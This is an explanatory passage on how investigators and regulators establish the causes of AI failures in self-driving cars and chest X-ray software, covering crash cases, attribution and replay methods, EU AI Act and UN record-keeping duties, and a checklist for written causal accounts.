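In June 2026, a Tesla left the road in Katy, Texas, at more than 70 mph, hit a house and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told police that the car's self-driving software was on. According to the NTSB's early findings, he had overridden the software by pressing the accelerator all the way down (Condon, 2026, *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*). NHTSA is investigating separately.

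If the findings hold, an attribution for the network's planned path would explain an output that wasn't controlling the car's speed. An investigator should therefore establish who was in control before asking which inputs affected the network's output. Condon's account mentions no attribution method, and the question so far has not required one.

Witnesses can be wrong about the input too. The NTSB also investigated two 2024 crashes in which Ford cars using BlueCruise, the company's hands-free system, hit stationary vehicles. In one, another driver said the stopped car's tail lights and hazard lights were off, but investigators found evidence that at least one tail light had been lit, according to WDBO's *Systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel don't improve*. Anyone who accepted the witness's account might have blamed the crash on an unlit car.

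### The same crashes with an end-to-end model

The Uber and Cruise investigators could read how the software classified each object and where it predicted the object would go. An end-to-end model would have left them only the sensor data and a planned path.

For a crash like the one in Tempe, the investigator could take the smallest distance between the planned path and the woman as the output to explain. If removing her from the images didn't change the path, the network had not responded to her. An attribution could then show what it responded to instead, perhaps the lane markings or the car's own speed. Next, the investigator could add things that might have made the network respond to her. If adding a crosswalk under her feet made the car brake, the network had probably learned to expect pedestrians only at crosswalks. Shuffling the earlier frames would test whether it used her movement.

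In San Francisco, a camera on the left side of the car showed the woman's legs throughout. An investigator could hide that camera's images and see whether the plan to move forward changed. If it didn't, the model wasn't using the clearest evidence that somebody was under the car. The training data might explain why, since few recordings would show a person there.

These results would be less direct than a log entry reading "side impact". An attribution can highlight the legs or the lane markings, but not an intermediate conclusion such as "she is beside the car", which an end-to-end model may never represent in readable form.

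### Medical errors leave a thinner record

The United States has no medical counterpart to the NTSB that publishes investigations of individual errors by AI systems. Hospitals and manufacturers send reports of injuries and malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which puts them in a public database called MAUDE. A report identifies the device and describes what happened, and the manufacturer adds codes for the problem and for the conclusion of its own investigation. The standard form has no field for the input image, the network's score or the threshold. The FDA warns that a report doesn't establish that the device caused the event.

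The database is better suited to recording broken parts than wrong diagnoses. If a network misses a collapsed lung and the radiologist agrees with it, the hospital may record the miss as the radiologist's error and never report the software.

Investigating properly why a patient received an unnecessary chest drain would require the processed X-ray and the version of the network that scored it. If these showed that a tube from earlier treatment had caused the false alarm, the hospital would still have to ask why nobody checked the X-ray before inserting the drain, and why the audit before purchase had missed the problem.

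EU law on medical devices partly protects the evidence. After a serious incident, a manufacturer must inform the authorities before altering the device in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the cause.

### Duties to keep records

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires AI systems that it classes as high-risk to be able to log events automatically, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the system is working. Providers and users must keep any logs they control for at least six months. The Act lists minimum contents for logs only for certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, and these logs must include the input data that led to a match. For other systems, a log might record that a network reported a healthy lung at 10:42 but not include the image. Six months is also a short time in medicine, because a missed cancer may not be discovered for years.

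UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane while the driver does something else. The car must record when the system switches on or off, when it asks the driver to take over, when the driver overrides it and when it starts an emergency manoeuvre. Such a record could settle a dispute about who was in control, as in Katy. But it wouldn't explain why a network failed to respond to a pedestrian, because it doesn't have to include the camera images. In January 2026, a working group approved a draft of a broader UN regulation on automated driving, which also calls for a safety case (a documented argument that the system is safe enough) and monitoring once the system is in use.

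The United States does not apply the UN regulations. *NTSB says 'automation overreliance' contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024* (Skores, 2026) reports the NTSB's findings that no federal rule requires systems like BlueCruise to record data during a crash, and that manufacturers often can't report such crashes properly as a result. NHTSA does require companies to report certain crashes and can investigate defects, but a recall may describe only the software's behaviour. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system* describes an August 2026 recall of 223 vehicles whose software might change lanes without yielding. A company can define and repair that defect without identifying which part of the input misled the software.

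### Duties to inform users and to explain a decision

Article 13 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe the system's accuracy and limitations and, where applicable, any features that help to explain its output. Under Article 14, the people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly and override it. The article mentions interpretation tools as something to take into account but doesn't specify any. A heatmap might help a provider meet these duties, although the experiments with clinicians give little reason to think that it makes oversight effective on its own.

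Article 86 goes furthest, because it gives individuals a right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation uses the output of an AI system, in one of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, to make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Because the explanation must cover the whole decision, a list of pixel scores would be neither necessary nor sufficient.

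Under a 2016 law, some software for health professionals is not a medical device if those professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations and don't have to rely primarily on them. The FDA's guidance on clinical decision support, revised in January 2026, recommends describing the software's inputs, logic and supporting evidence in plain language. The exemption gives companies a reason to explain their software, but it doesn't cover software that analyses medical images, so even a good heatmap can't exempt a chest X-ray network from device regulation.

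ISO/PAS 8800, a specification published in December 2024, covers AI safety in road vehicles. It is voluntary unless a contract or regulator makes it binding. It guides manufacturers in arguing that their AI is safe enough and in continuing to check this after release. Attributions could be part of the evidence, alongside test results and an analysis of the training data.

The table shows how far each rule reaches.

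| Rule | Main duty | Chest X-ray network | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | Keep records | From August 2028 | Not directly |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Inform users and enable oversight | From August 2028 | Not directly |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Explain a decision to the person affected | Generally not | No |
| FDA decision-support guidance | Let clinicians review the basis of the advice | No exemption for image analysis | No |
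| UN Regulation 157 | Keep records | No | Lane-keeping systems, in countries that apply it |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Build and maintain a safety argument | No | Voluntary |

The EU has postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Medical devices that need an outside body's approval belong to the second group, but software for triaging emergency patients is a listed use, so Article 86 can apply to it. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to the part of the Act that covers vehicles. Articles 12 to 14 don't apply directly to vehicles, but the Commission must take their requirements into account when it writes vehicle rules.

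None of these rules requires attribution, and producing a heatmap would not by itself satisfy any of them.

### What a written account of the cause should contain

The readers of an account may want different things from it. McDermid and colleagues distinguish investigators, who recommend how to avoid another accident, from courts, which determine liability. The NTSB does not assign blame, and US law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages. Lawyers may therefore have to establish the cause again from the original evidence, so the account should let somebody else repeat the work. It should contain:

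- the output under investigation, the moment it occurred, and what the correct output would have been;
- who or what was in control, and the evidence for this;
- the input, model version, settings and map, with the location of the preserved copies and a record of who has had access to them;
- whether a second run gave the same output, and how large any difference was;
- a timeline that separates logged events from the investigator's inferences;
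- the attribution method, if there was one, with its baseline, the parts it scored and the results of any checks on it;
- every replay, including those that changed nothing, with a note of any that altered several things at once;
- the other causes that the investigator considered, and the reason for rejecting each;
- the decisions by people that allowed the error to happen or to cause harm, including the choice of training data;
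- who did the work, who paid for it, and what the company withheld or redacted;
- how certain the conclusion is, and what further evidence could change it.
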